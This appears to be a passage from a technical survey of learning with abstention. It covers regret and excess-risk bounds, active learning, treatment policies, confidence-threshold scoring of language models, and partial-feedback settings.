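Daga and Ramu (2026) note in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* that threshold rules with m possible cutoffs have Littlestone dimension log₂ m, rounded down. The dimension is 9 for a thousand cutoffs and 19 for a million. If the cutoff can be any real number between 0 and 1, the dimension is infinite and the method stops working.

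*The Dimension of Self-Directed Learning* (2024) shows this by repeated halving. The tree starts at the midpoint, 1/2, then continues with 1/4 and 3/4, the midpoints of the two halves, and so on. Every interval has a midpoint, so the tree never ends and Corollary 13 gives no guarantee.

No other algorithm can do better here. Suppose the environment flips a fair coin for each label and always shows the midpoint of the interval where the cutoff could still be. Some cutoff fits all the labels, so the best rule has no loss. The learner's answers are wrong half the time, and each abstention adds c to its loss, so its regret is at least cT. Abstaining in every round achieves this bound. With c = 0.49, the regret is at least 490 after 1,000 rounds. Counting mistakes and abstentions separately does not help either. Zhang and Chaudhuri point out that any finite limit on mistakes leaves the number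 of abstentions unbounded when there are infinitely many thresholds.

However, the halving strategy needs increasingly precise numbers. After 20 rounds, the remaining interval is less than a millionth as wide as the original. If the instrument can distinguish only a million cutoffs, the learner can treat each as an expert, and the ordinary bound at c = 0.49 is 352. The bound from Corollary 13, which uses the Littlestone dimension L instead of the number of rules, would be about 5,750 with L = 19, a million rounds, and the corrected learning rate. The learner should therefore use the number of rules in this case.

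The same approach works for rules that predict 1 inside a band and 0 outside it. Daga and Ramu derived an exact formula for the Littlestone dimension of these rules, which gives 38 for bands on a million points. There are about 500 billion such bands, but the bound is only 687 because it depends on the logarithm of that number.

Other work on real-valued cutoffs changes the benchmark or the environment. *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (2025) uses weaker benchmarks, including one that requires rules to classify cases with a margin. The margin requirement weakens the halving strategy, because that strategy uses cases that lie closer and closer to the cutoff. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) studies the same model of inserted inputs as Blanchard and colleagues. In this model, both mistakes and abstentions on ordinary inputs can grow more slowly than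 T whenever the VC dimension is finite, which covers thresholds because their VC dimension is 1. But for some sets of rules, even with VC dimension 1, a learner can reduce one of these counts only by letting the other grow like a power of T.

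## The same effect when learning from a fixed sample

No online learner can learn rules with a real-valued cutoff when the environment chooses the cases, but these rules are easy to learn from random cases. Suppose a disease is present exactly when a blood reading is above some unknown cutoff, and a clinic has readings and diagnoses for a random sample of 999 patients. The cutoff must lie between the highest reading among the healthy patients and the lowest among the sick ones. On average, at most 2 in 1,000 future patients will have a reading in that gap.

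Learning from a fixed sample has its own slow and fast rates. A learner that must always answer is generally limited to the slow rate. As in online prediction, a learner can reach the fast rate if it can abstain for a loss slightly below the expected loss of a random guess.

### Excess risk and the VC dimension

The learner receives n labeled cases, drawn independently from one unknown distribution. From these it must produce a classifier, a rule that responds to every possible case, and it gets no feedback afterward. The classifier's risk is its expected loss on a new case from the same distribution, which equals the probability of a mistake plus c times the probability of abstaining.

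A class of classifiers that never abstain replaces the N experts. Excess risk is the learner's risk minus the lowest risk of any classifier in the class. It corresponds to regret divided by the number of rounds, so constant regret corresponds to an excess risk of order 1/n, and the slow rate corresponds to an excess risk of order 1/√n.

The class may be infinite, so we measure its size by its VC dimension d instead of log N. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of cases that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds, which predict 1 above a cutoff and 0 below it, have d = 1, because they can't label the lower of two readings 1 and the higher one 0. Intervals, which predict 1 inside a band and 0 outside it, have d = 2, because no interval contains the outer two of three points without the middle one. The logarithm of the number of different labelings that a class of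 VC dimension d can produce on n cases is at most of order d log(n/d). For example, thresholds produce only 1,001 labelings on 1,000 distinct readings. The quantity d log(n/d) therefore replaces the log N used for a finite list of experts.

### Why choosing the best record is slow

Empirical risk minimization chooses the classifier with the fewest mistakes on the sample. In the agnostic case, where the class may contain no perfect classifier, its excess risk is of order √(d/n). Without further assumptions, no learner that must always answer can guarantee a better rate.

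The difficulty comes from classifiers that have similar error rates but disagree often. Suppose two classifiers disagree on a share D of all cases. Exactly one of them is right on each of those cases, and they have the same loss on the rest. If each is right about half the time where they disagree, the difference between their error rates on a sample of n examples has a standard deviation of about √(D/n). With 10,000 examples and disagreement on 20 percent of cases, that is 0.45 percentage points. A learner can't reliably detect a smaller true difference from the sample, and if it chooses the worse classifier, its error rate is higher by the whole difference.

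Margin assumptions help by ruling out this situation. If Massart's condition holds with parameter h and the class contains the best possible classifier, then any classifier with excess risk r disagrees with the best one on at most a fraction r/h of cases. The sampling error is then about √(r/(hn)). Since r can't be much larger than this error, r is at most of order 1/(hn).

Rates can be slow even without noisy labels. As Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy recount, Kääriäinen showed in 2006 that a learner may be unable to get its excess risk below order 1/√n even if each case fully determines its label. This can happen whenever the class contains two classifiers that disagree on infinitely many cases and the true rule lies outside the class. A learner that has seen only a few of those cases cannot tell which classifier is right more often on the rest.

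### Abstaining where good classifiers disagree

Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy let the learner abstain on exactly the cases that cause this problem. Their Algorithm 2.3 takes 2n examples, a price c and a failure probability δ, and works as follows.

1. On the first n examples, find a classifier g with the fewest mistakes.
2. Keep every classifier f whose error rate on those examples exceeds g's by at most a constant times α² + α√D, where D is the share of the examples on which f and g disagree and α² = (d log(n/d) + log(1/δ))/n.
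3. Pair each remaining f with g. The pair gives their common answer where they agree and abstains where they disagree.
4. On the other n examples, compute the average loss of each pair at price c, and output the pair with the lowest.

The remaining classifiers include g itself, and pairing g with itself gives a classifier that never abstains. The learner can therefore answer every case if that works best on the second half of the data.

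Theorem 2.1 holds for any class of VC dimension d, any distribution of the examples, any δ between 0 and 1 and any positive price c up to 1/2. With probability at least 1 − δ, the output's risk at price c exceeds the lowest risk in the class by at most a constant times

(d log(n/d) + log(1/δ)) / (n(1/2 − c)).

The constant is the same for every class, distribution and price, and any logarithm below 1 is replaced by 1. The theorem requires no margin assumption. The bound falls like (log n)/n for any fixed price c below 1/2, but it is infinite at c = 1/2.

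The fast rate comes from the lower loss of abstaining where f and g disagree. There, one of them is right, so their average loss is 1/2, while abstaining has a loss of c. Everywhere else the pair has the same loss as f and g. So the risk of the pair is the average risk of f and g minus (1/2 − c)D. In the table, n is a million, c is 0.49, and one of the two classifiers is the best in the class, while the other's error rate is higher by √(D/n).

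| Share of cases on which they disagree | Extra mistakes of the worse classifier, per million cases | Excess loss of the pair, per million cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10 | 4 |
| 0.06% | 24 | 6 |
| 1% | 100 | −50 |
| 20% | 447 | −1,776 |

The sampling error grows like √D and the discount grows like D. Confusing the two classifiers therefore does little harm when they rarely disagree, and when they disagree often, the discount exceeds the harm. In this example, the pair's excess loss is at most 6.25 per million for any D. For a whole class, the error is of order α√D + α². Subtracting the discount leaves at most order α²/(1/2 − c), the bound in the theorem.

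Step 3 considers only pairs that include g. This is enough because if two of the remaining classifiers disagree on a share D of cases, at least one of them disagrees with g on a share of at least D/2. The learner can therefore get at least half of the largest discount available from any pair.

The learner loses little by using this method even if abstaining turns out to be no better than guessing. If a fair coin toss replaces every abstention, the excess risk is, with high probability, at most of order √(d log(n/d)/n) (Proposition 2.4), which is the slow rate up to a logarithmic factor. If the data satisfy Massart's condition and the class contains the best possible classifier, the share of cases on which the algorithm abstains is at most of order d log(n/d)/(h²n), so abstentions become rare as the sample grows.

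Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy also use abstention as an intermediate step for a learner that must answer. Suppose no two classifiers in the class disagree on more than m cases, and Massart's condition holds with a known h, but the best possible classifier may lie outside the class. The learner runs the algorithm with c = (1 − h)/2. It then takes n fresh examples and, for each case on which it would have abstained, predicts the label that appears most often for that case. It fills in at most m cases this way, and its excess risk is of order (d log(n/d) + m + log(1/δ))/(hn). Choosing the classifier with the fewest mistakes can still give the slow rate under these conditions. The result does not cover thresholds or intervals on the real line, for which m is infinite.

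### How the method differs from the online one

Both algorithms treat disagreement as a reason to abstain. The online learner takes the weighted vote of all the experts and then abstains at random, while the classifier learned from a fixed sample uses only two members of the class and is deterministic. It doesn't need randomness because new cases come from a fixed distribution and don't depend on its answers. In Cover's two-expert example, a deterministic learner fails because the environment can react to its answers.

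The two proofs have little in common. The online proof compares the learner's loss with the mix loss in each round and holds for any sequence. The proof for fixed samples uses empirical process theory, which deals with how far averages over a random sample can differ from the true means, for all the functions in a class at once. The margin in step 2 comes from a result of this kind. It has to be wide enough to keep the best classifier in the class, and narrow enough that every other classifier it keeps is nearly as good.

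The online algorithm can also learn from a fixed sample through online-to-batch conversion, which picks one of its n saved rules at random. For 1,000 experts, a million examples and c = 0.49, the regret bound of 176 becomes an expected excess risk of at most 0.000176. This bound has an explicit constant and no log n, but it is an average over samples, so samples on which the learner beats the benchmark can offset others on which it does badly. Audibert showed in 2008 that a similar method for the squared loss, which averages the saved rules, has a fast rate on average but not with high probability. Turning an infinite class into a list of experts also makes the bound depend on the Littlestone dimension again, which is infinite for thresholds on the real line.

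Both approaches require a lot of computation. Finding the classifier with the fewest mistakes is computationally hard for many classes, and the algorithm for fixed samples has to do that and then search through all the near-best classifiers.

### Requesting fewer labels

Active learning, in which the learner chooses which labels to request, suits applications where unlabeled cases are plentiful and labels are expensive. If some threshold classifies every case correctly, binary search finds it to within an error of ε with about log(1/ε) labels, whereas a random sample needs about 1/ε. Noise can remove this advantage, but Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention*, showed that letting the learner abstain restores it.

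Their simplest example has a single possible case, whose label is 1 with probability either 1/2 + ε or 1/2 − ε. The class contains one classifier that answers 0 and one that answers 1. To find the better of the two, a learner needs on the order of 1/ε² labels, or about a million for ε = 0.001. But a learner that always abstains at c = 0.49 requests no labels, and its risk of 0.49 is lower than the better classifier's risk of 0.499.

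The general algorithm works in rounds, and the batch of cases doubles in size each round. The learner requests labels only for cases on which the remaining classifiers disagree, then discards classifiers that make clearly too many mistakes. It also measures how widely the remaining classifiers disagree. If the disagreement is large for the size of the batch, the learner pairs two of them as before and stops. With high probability, that pair has a lower risk than the best classifier in the class, so no more labels are needed. If the disagreement is small, the next batch will contain few cases that need labels.

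For thresholds at a fixed price c below one half, the number of labels needed for an excess risk of ε is of order log²(1/ε), compared with 1/ε² if the learner must always answer. The hidden constant includes 1/(1/2 − c)², so it is large when the price is close to one half. At c = 0.49 this term is 10,000. Leaving out the other constants, the theorem then gives about 1.9 million labels for ε = 0.0001, against 100 million without abstention. For ε = 0.001 it gives 1.3 million against 1 million, so at this price abstention improves the guarantee only when the learner needs high accuracy. For other classes, the bound also depends on how fast the region of disagreement shrinks as the remaining classifiers become more alike.

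The learner achieves these gains without abstaining everywhere. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy prove that the final classifier abstains on at most a fraction 4ε/h of cases if Massart's condition holds with parameter h, the class contains the best possible classifier, and 1/2 − c is at most h/4.

### Choosing treatments

*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to decisions such as which patients should get a drug. A policy assigns each patient to treatment or no treatment, and the learner looks for the policy with the best average outcome. The data show each patient's outcome only under the option they received. If the probability of each assignment is known, as in a randomized trial, the learner can correct for this by dividing each outcome by the probability of the assignment that produced it.

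A policy that abstains on a patient earns the average of the outcomes under the two options plus a bonus b, which plays the role of 1/2 − c. The learner finds the policy with the best estimated outcome on half of the data, collects the near-best policies, abstains where one of them disagrees with the best, and chooses among these abstaining policies on the other half. With probability at least 1 − δ, its average reward falls short of the best policy's by at most a constant times

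(d log(n/d) + log(1/δ)) / (bnκ²),

where κ is a lower limit on the probability of either option for every kind of patient. In a trial that assigns half of the patients to each option, 1/κ² is 4. If only one patient in ten gets the drug, it is 100, and the learner needs roughly 25 times as much data for the same guarantee. When b is zero, the bound returns to the slow rate.

The bonus must correspond to something real, which depends on what happens to a patient after the learner abstains. Sawarni and colleagues also consider a learner that hands those patients to an existing policy. It tries several values of b and adopts a new policy only if a test on separate data shows that it outperforms the existing one. In simulations with at least 1,000 data points, this method improved on the existing policy more often than the alternatives, and it adopted a worse policy at most 5 percent of the time.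 With 500 or fewer data points, it worked better to test the policy with the best estimated outcome, without any abstention.

### Scoring language models by a confidence threshold

Most benchmarks for language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing is always the better choice. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers nearly all of them and is wrong more than three quarters of the time, but its accuracy is slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which makes far fewer mistakes because it often abstains.

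They propose stating a threshold t in the question itself. A right answer scores 1, an abstention t and a wrong answer 0. A model that is right with probability p* then expects a score of p* from answering, so it should answer if p* is above t. Subtracting each score from 1 turns it into a loss of 0 for a right answer, 1 − t for an abstention and 1 for a mistake. This is the loss in Chow's rule, with price

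c = 1 − t.

A penalty can create the same incentive, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −t/(1 − t) for a mistake, where t is the confidence threshold for answering. An earlier version of the paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), suggested thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9.

| Threshold (t) | Penalty for a mistake | Abstention price (c) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 1 |
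| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.1 |

Stating the threshold matters because the right amount of abstention depends on it. No imperfect model can be best for every penalty if the grader keeps the penalty secret, but a single model can adjust if the question includes it. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple remedy for made-up answers on four models, among them GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers are inconsistent. This reduced both mistakes and accuracy, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it.

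Developers can train models with the same scores. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that training with one fixed penalty teaches a model one fixed threshold, and presents a method that lets the user set the confidence target. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent score, 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one, and notes that the score gives the model an incentive but does not ensure that it can accurately estimate its own chance of being right. A model has to learn to make that estimate from data.

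### What abstention gains when some rule is never wrong

Jiang's results cover two labels and a class in which some rule is always right, and they apply directly to this scoring. A learner that must answer already has a fast rate in this setting, with an expected loss of order d/n. Abstention can lower this loss but can't change how it falls with n. Jiang defines the gain from abstention as the smallest expected loss a learner can guarantee if it must answer, divided by the smallest it can guarantee if it may abstain.

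Abstention helps only if t is above 1/2, and it then reduces the loss by a factor of at most 1/(2c), because a learner can always replace its abstentions with coin tosses, which multiplies the loss from those rounds by 1/(2c) and leaves the rest unchanged. This limit is 5 at t = 0.9 (c = 0.1), 2 at t = 0.75 (c = 0.25) and only 1.02 at t = 0.51 (c = 0.49). So a price of 0.49, which turns a slow rate into a fast one on noisy data, reduces the loss by at most 2 percent when some rule is perfect. The factor 1/(1/2 − c) in Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy's bound also disappears in this case, because it comes from the difficulty of comparing classifiers that are all sometimes wrong.

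The table gives the order of the best guaranteed loss for three classes when t is close to 1 and the sample is large. A dictator is a rule that copies one of M yes-or-no features, and the dictator class also includes the rule that always predicts 0.

| Class | Loss if the learner must answer | Loss if it may abstain | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoffs on a line | 1/n | c/n | 1/c |
| Dictators, with M large | (log M)/n | (log M)/(n log(1/c)) | log(1/c) |
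| Intervals | 1/n | 1/n | constant |

With a cutoff, the learner can identify the cases whose labels are uncertain. Given n examples, a new case is uncertain only if it is closer to the cutoff than every example on its side, which has probability at most 2/(n + 1). A learner that abstains on uncertain cases therefore has an expected loss of at most 2c/(n + 1). A learner that must answer could copy the label of the nearest example to the left, and it would be wrong with probability at most 1/(n + 1). With 999 examples and t = 0.9, these bounds are 0.0002 and 0.001.

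With intervals, even if every example has label 0, a narrow interval could still lie in any gap between them. Answering 0 is nearly always right, but to rule out mistakes the learner would have to abstain on every new case. In the worst case, an exception has probability c, so answering 0 has the same expected loss as abstaining. Jiang calculates the gain for a simplified problem in which the learner sees every label but one. If any one of 100 cases may be the exception and t is 0.9, the gain is only 1.08.

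Dictators fall in between because there are too few of them to create many exceptions. With 1,023 features the class has 1,024 rules, so the learner starts with at most 10 bits of uncertainty about which one is right. A hidden label that is an exception with probability 0.1 accounts for 0.47 bits, so the environment can't keep many labels in that state. Jiang's bounds show that the gain in the hidden-label problem for these rules is at least 2.3 for c = 0.1, 4.0 for c = 0.01 and 5.7 for c = 0.001. Each tenfold reduction in c adds about 1.7 to this lower bound, while the upper limit of 1/(2c) rises from 5 to 500 over the same range.

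Jiang's main theorem covers every class through a structure called a panel system. Take at most n + 1 cases and a reference labeling of them. A panel system consists of some sets of k − 1 of these cases and some sets of k, such that each smaller set lies inside at least a of the larger ones and each larger set contains at least b of the smaller ones. The class must also contain, for every one of these sets, a rule that differs from the reference labeling on exactly that set. The value of the system is the smaller of a and b·t/(1 − t). If π is the largest value that the class allows and t is at least 1/2, the best guaranteed loss lies between

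cπ / (4e(n + 1)) and 4cπ / (n + 1).

The lower bound excludes classes so simple that one example identifies the right rule. A small set and a larger one that contains it represent two labelings that differ in a single case, so the other n labels don't determine that case's label. Moving a cutoff one step in either direction gives at most two such neighbors, so π is never more than 2 and the loss falls in proportion to c. For intervals, the reference labeling can be all zeros. The empty set is then the only smaller set and each single case is a larger one, so a = n + 1 and b = 1. This makes π at least 9 at t = 0.9 once there are eight examples, and π grows like 1/c as t approaches 1, which cancels the factor c in front.

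The full gain of 1/(2c) occurs when facts follow no pattern, so that knowing some labels doesn't help predict the others. The gain is then exactly 1, 2 and 5 at the thresholds 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. A learner can know only the facts in its sample, so its loss depends on the probability that a new question concerns a fact it hasn't seen. On average, this probability equals the share of examples whose fact appears exactly once in a sample that is one example larger. If the share is 20 percent, the expected loss is 0.1 for a learner that must answer yes or no and 0.02 for one that may abstain at t = 0.9.

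The same share appears in the analysis of language models by Kalai and colleagues. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has learned only to predict text should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. But Jiang's theorem applies to questions with two possible answers, and a birthday has 365. A blind guess at an unseen birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so abstaining is better than guessing at any threshold above 1/365, including those below one half for which Jiang finds no gain.

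## When the benchmark may abstain or the answer stays hidden

The constant bound on regret depends on only the learner being allowed to abstain, so that the benchmark is an expert that answers in every round. It also depends on the environment revealing the label in every round, even when the learner abstains. Letting the experts abstain brings back the slow rate. Hiding the label after abstentions does little harm by itself, but hiding it after answers can do a lot of harm.

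### One expert that always abstains

Two experts are enough to show this. One always abstains, losing c in every round, and the other always predicts 1. Before the game, the environment secretly sets the probability of label 0 to either c + 1/√T or c − 1/√T, and it then draws each label independently. If the probability is c + 1/√T, the abstaining expert loses 1/√T less per round on average than the other expert, and if it is c − 1/√T, the abstaining expert loses 1/√T more.

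For c = 0.4 and a million rounds, the two probabilities are 0.401 and 0.399, and following the wrong expert adds 0.001 to the expected loss in each round. The learner sees every label but needs a long time to tell the two cases apart. After 60,000 rounds, the expected number of 0s differs between them by 120, which is one standard deviation of the count. The best guess about which case holds is then wrong 31 percent of the time, and after 240,000 rounds, 16 percent. Multiplying the chance of a wrong guess by 0.001 and summing over all rounds gives about 111. In at least one of the two cases, the learner's expected loss must exceed the better expert's by that much. For other values of T, the same sum is about 0.11√T, so the regret has the slow rate.

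The learner falls further behind the best expert if the environment makes each label 0 with probability 0.4. Abstaining and answering 1 then have the same expected loss, and answering 0 is worse, so every learner has an expected loss of at least 400,000 over a million rounds. The expert that always predicts 1 also has an expected loss of 400,000, with a standard deviation of 490. The better of the two experts in hindsight therefore finishes about 195 ahead of the learner on average. With 1,000 experts that each toss a coin every round to choose between abstaining and predicting 1, the best finishes about 790 ahead.

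This is the usual coin-flip argument with a biased coin instead of a fair one. A fair coin gives the environment no lasting advantage over a learner that can abstain, because abstaining is better than either answer. But at a probability of 0.4, Chow's rule is indifferent between abstaining and answering, so abstaining doesn't lower the learner's expected loss and can't offset the best expert's luck.

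The mix-loss proof fails at the same point. Suppose the two experts have equal weight and η = 0.04. The mix loss is 0.1992 if the label is 1 and 0.6982 if it is 0, which averages to 0.3988 with weights 0.6 and 0.4. The learner's expected loss, averaged with the same weights, is at least 0.4 whatever the learner does, so its expected loss exceeds the mix loss for at least one label. A lower learning rate narrows the difference but never removes it.

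When the experts can also abstain, the regret gets no worse than the slow rate. An abstaining expert's loss still lies between 0 and 1, so a learner that copies a randomly drawn expert, abstentions included, keeps the old guarantee of √(T log N / 2). But the constant bound no longer holds, so the objection that the learner has an action the benchmark lacks is right in that respect.

### Which actions reveal the label

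*Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (Antos, Bartók and colleagues, 2011) shows how regret depends on what the learner observes. In a partial-monitoring game, the learner chooses an action and receives a signal that may or may not reveal the outcome. The benchmark is the best single action in hindsight. The paper's theorem covers games with two outcomes and a sequence of outcomes fixed in advance, and it applies directly to a learner with three actions: answer 0, answer 1 and abstain. The benchmark may then be always abstaining.

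To apply the theorem, we list the actions that are best for some probability of label 1, in order of that probability. If c is below 1/2, the list is answer 0, abstain, answer 1, as in Chow's rule. If c is above 1/2, abstaining is never best, so it is not on the list. The regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, unless two neighboring actions on the list both leave the label hidden. If they do, and some other action reveals it, the regret is of order T^(2/3).

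| When the learner sees the label | Price below 1/2 | Price above 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| In every round | √T | √T |
| Only after answering | √T | √T |
| Only after abstaining | √T | T^(2/3) |

The exception in the table arises because requesting information adds to the loss. Antos and colleagues give the example of a spam filter that loses 1 for each mistake and 1 for each label it requests from the user. In the hard case, spam and legitimate mail are almost equally common. With k requests, the filter can detect a difference in frequency of about 1/√k, but the requests add a loss of order k. If it misses a difference of that size, it loses about an extra 1/√k in each of the T rounds. The two losses balance when k is about T^(2/3), which is 10,000 requests in a million rounds.

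When the price c is below 1/2, the learner needs to know only which side of c and of 1 − c the label probability lies on. Near these thresholds, abstaining and answering have almost the same expected loss, so looking at a label adds almost no loss. *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) describes the general distinction, in which regret is of order √T if the learner can get the information it needs with little added loss, and T^(2/3) if getting it adds a lot of loss.

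### Experts that abstain and labels that disappear

*Online Learning with Abstention* (Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues, 2018) changes both the benchmark and the feedback. Each expert consists of a predictor and a rule for when to abstain. In each round the learner sees a case, chooses an expert and does what that expert does. It sees the label only if it answers, and it loses c if it abstains. One of the paper's examples is a voice assistant that tells the user it did not understand. The user rephrases the question, and the assistant gets no feedback on whether its first guess would have been right.

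A feedback graph describes what the learner sees. Each expert is a point, and an arrow runs from one expert to another if following the first reveals the loss of the second. An expert that answers has arrows to all experts, including itself, since the label determines everyone's loss. An expert that abstains has arrows only to itself and to others that abstain on the same case, whose loss is known to be c. The graph changes with each case, but following an expert always reveals that expert's own loss. *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (Alon, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2015) showed that graphs with this property allow regret of order √T, while graphs in which some losses can be seen only by choosing a different action generally lead to regret of order T^(2/3).

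For labels that an adversary chooses, Cortes and colleagues use a form of exponential weights called EXP3-ABS. The learner divides each loss it observes by the probability that it would observe that loss. If experts holding 10 percent of the weight answer and the rest abstain, the learner sees the label with probability 0.1, and each loss it sees then counts ten times. On average the estimates are correct. The regret is at most

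√(2(c² + 1)·T log N).

With 1,000 experts, a million rounds and c = 0.4, this bound is about 4,000, compared with 1,858 for a learner that sees every label. In the factor c² + 1, the first term comes from abstaining experts, whose losses are always known and add at most c² to the variance of the estimates in each round. The second comes from answering experts, whose losses add at most 1, however rarely the learner sees them. If the learner saw only the loss of the expert it followed, its regret would grow like √N instead of √log N.

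The slow rate here comes from the abstaining experts. In the derivation with two experts, the learner sees every label and still cannot avoid regret of order √T, so revealing the missing labels would improve only the constant.

### What hiding the label costs by itself

Neu and Zhivotovskiy wrote that it was unclear whether the techniques of Cortes and colleagues could give a fast rate. The derivation below combines the two papers' methods to show that those techniques can if the experts always answer.

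Let m be the share of the weight on the minority label. The original rule abstains with probability 2m. The learner now replaces half of those abstentions with a fair coin toss between the two labels, so it abstains with probability m. Since m is at most 1/2, the learner sees the label with probability s of at least 1/2. Whenever it sees the label, it multiplies the weight of each wrong expert by e^(−η/s) instead of e^(−η), to make up for the rounds it missed.

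Averaged over whether the learner sees the label, the mix loss in a round equals the original mix loss at a learning rate of η/s, which is at most 2η. The coin tosses give up half of the discount, as if the price were halfway between c and 1/2. The corrected version of Lemma 4 then applies with η = (1 − 2c)/(3 − 2c), and the regret is at most

(3 − 2c)·log N / (1 − 2c).

With 1,000 experts, this bound is 76 at c = 0.40 and 698 at c = 0.49, compared with 21 and 176 when every label is visible. Hiding the label after abstentions therefore makes the bound about four times larger, but it still doesn't depend on T.

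Montasser found a similarly small effect in the model with inserted inputs, where mistakes and abstentions count separately. When the environment hides the label after each abstention, the bound on excess mistakes has the same form, even when the benchmark counts only the rounds in which the learner answered. The bound on abstentions changes only in a term that grows like a power of log T.

### A trap when the data are random

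If cases and labels are independent draws from a fixed distribution, a learner would normally use UCB, which averages each expert's observed losses, subtracts an allowance for uncertainty, and follows the expert with the lowest result. Cortes and colleagues show that these averages can be badly wrong if the learner updates every expert whose loss it sees.

Their example has a cautious expert that abstains on half of all cases and a bold expert that never abstains. They give no numbers, but these illustrate the problem. The price of abstaining is 0.3. When both experts answer, the cautious one errs 10 percent of the time and the bold one 30 percent. When the cautious expert abstains, the bold one is always right. The average loss is 0.2 for the cautious expert and 0.15 for the bold one.

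Suppose the learner has settled on the cautious expert. It sees labels only when that expert answers, so its average loss for the bold expert approaches 0.3. Since 0.3 is higher than 0.2, the learner does not switch, and it loses an extra 0.05 every round from then on. EXP3-ABS avoids this by choosing experts at random and correcting for the probability of seeing each loss. UCB cannot make this correction because its choices are not random.

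One safe remedy is to pass information from one expert to another only if the second abstains whenever the first does. If the first expert answers, the learner sees the label. If it abstains, so does the second, whose loss is then c. The learner can therefore always update the second expert, and the average is unbiased. But few pairs of experts meet this condition.

The UCB-GT algorithm relaxes this condition. The learner tracks how often the first expert abstains on a case that the second would answer, and shares information between them as long as this is rare enough. The limit is set so that any bias has little effect. When the second expert's loss is missing, the learner records it as zero, which favors experts it knows less about and so keeps it from neglecting them.

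Cortes and colleagues tested UCB-GT on ten datasets with 2,100 experts, 10,000 rounds and abstention prices of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. It had lower regret than both ordinary UCB and the version with the safe remedy on every dataset, and on most of them it performed nearly as well as a learner that saw every label. UCB-GT shared information between one and three million pairs of experts, compared with about 200,000 for the safe version. The experts were randomly generated linear classifiers with ring-shaped abstention regions, so the results are better evidence of how the learners compare than of how well any of them would work with good predictors.

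### Thumbs up, thumbs down or no answer

A chatbot usually gets even less feedback. A user may mark an answer as right or wrong but rarely supplies the correct one, and has nothing to mark if the chatbot declines to answer. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) studies this setting. A language model produces an answer with a confidence score, and the learner shows the answer only if the score reaches a threshold. The learner chooses the threshold each round from a grid of 1,000 values. An adversary may choose the questions and correct answers in response to what the learner has done.

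The aim is to keep the share of wrong answers among those given, called the selective risk, near a target α, while abstaining as little as possible. Lee and colleagues combine the two goals in a single loss. Rescaled so that a mistake costs 1, their recommended setting charges

c = α + 1/√T

for each abstention. For a target of 5 percent and 30,000 rounds, the price is about 0.056. The problem is thus a game with priced abstention in which the thresholds are the experts.

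The ExAUL algorithm learns about many thresholds from each mark. If the score is 0.7 and the learner shows the answer, it would also have shown it under every threshold up to 0.7, so the mark gives the loss for all of them. If the learner abstains, it knows the loss for every threshold under which it would also have abstained. The regret is therefore of order √(T log N) for N thresholds, the same order as with full feedback. Updating only the chosen threshold would increase the regret by a factor of √N, or about 32 for N = 1,000.

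The benchmark accounts for the slow rate here as well, since it is the best threshold and any threshold may abstain. But Lee and colleagues need such a benchmark for their main guarantee. The highest threshold abstains every time and loses cT in total. Suppose the learner gives n answers, of which W are wrong. Its loss is W + c(T − n), and this can exceed cT by at most the regret, so

W ≤ cn + regret.

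If the learner keeps answering a sizable fraction of the questions, the share of wrong answers falls to about c, which is close to α, as the regret per round shrinks. Low regret against experts that always answer would not guarantee this, because all of them might be wrong half the time.

The guarantee is loose for realistic numbers of rounds. With 1,000 thresholds, 30,000 rounds and 95 percent confidence, their theorem allows about 2,250 wrong answers beyond the target share. If the learner answered every question with a target of 5 percent, the theorem would allow about 3,750 mistakes instead of the target's 1,500.

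The experiments measured selective risk and how often the learner abstained, using GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.1 8B on two collections of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. A smaller model marked the answers and agreed with human markers about 92 percent of the time. ExAUL's selective risk stayed closer to the target than that of a version without the shared updates, but it did not always meet the target. In random mixtures of the two collections with a target of 10 percent, GPT-5.4's selective risk rose from 7.0 percent when a fifth of the questions came from Natural Questions, the harder collection, to 13.8 percent when four fifths did. In simulated conversations with the same target, its selective risk was about 11 percent after 15,000 rounds and still falling, compared with 19 percent for a model that always answered.

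### When only the person asked reveals the answer

If abstaining means sending a case to a person, the system often receives the label only when it abstains. The person's decision reveals the label, and nobody checks the cases the system answers by itself.

Gangrade, Kag and colleagues (2021), in *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*, study this case using the example of a battery-powered device that can send hard inputs to an accurate model on a server. They count mistakes and abstentions separately. Their benchmark is the classifier that abstains least often among those in a given class that make no mistakes.

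In the method of Gangrade and colleagues, the learner keeps a list of the classifiers it has not seen make a mistake. If they all agree on what to do, the learner does it. Otherwise it abstains with a small probability p, which lets it see the label and remove any classifier that was wrong, and with the remaining probability it gives an answer from one of the classifiers still on the list. The learner abstains at most about pT more times than the benchmark, and its mistakes are at most of order (N log N)/p. With p of order 1/√T, both grow like √T. Changing p reduces one count only by raising the other, and Gangrade and colleagues prove that no method can improve the rates at which the two counts trade off.

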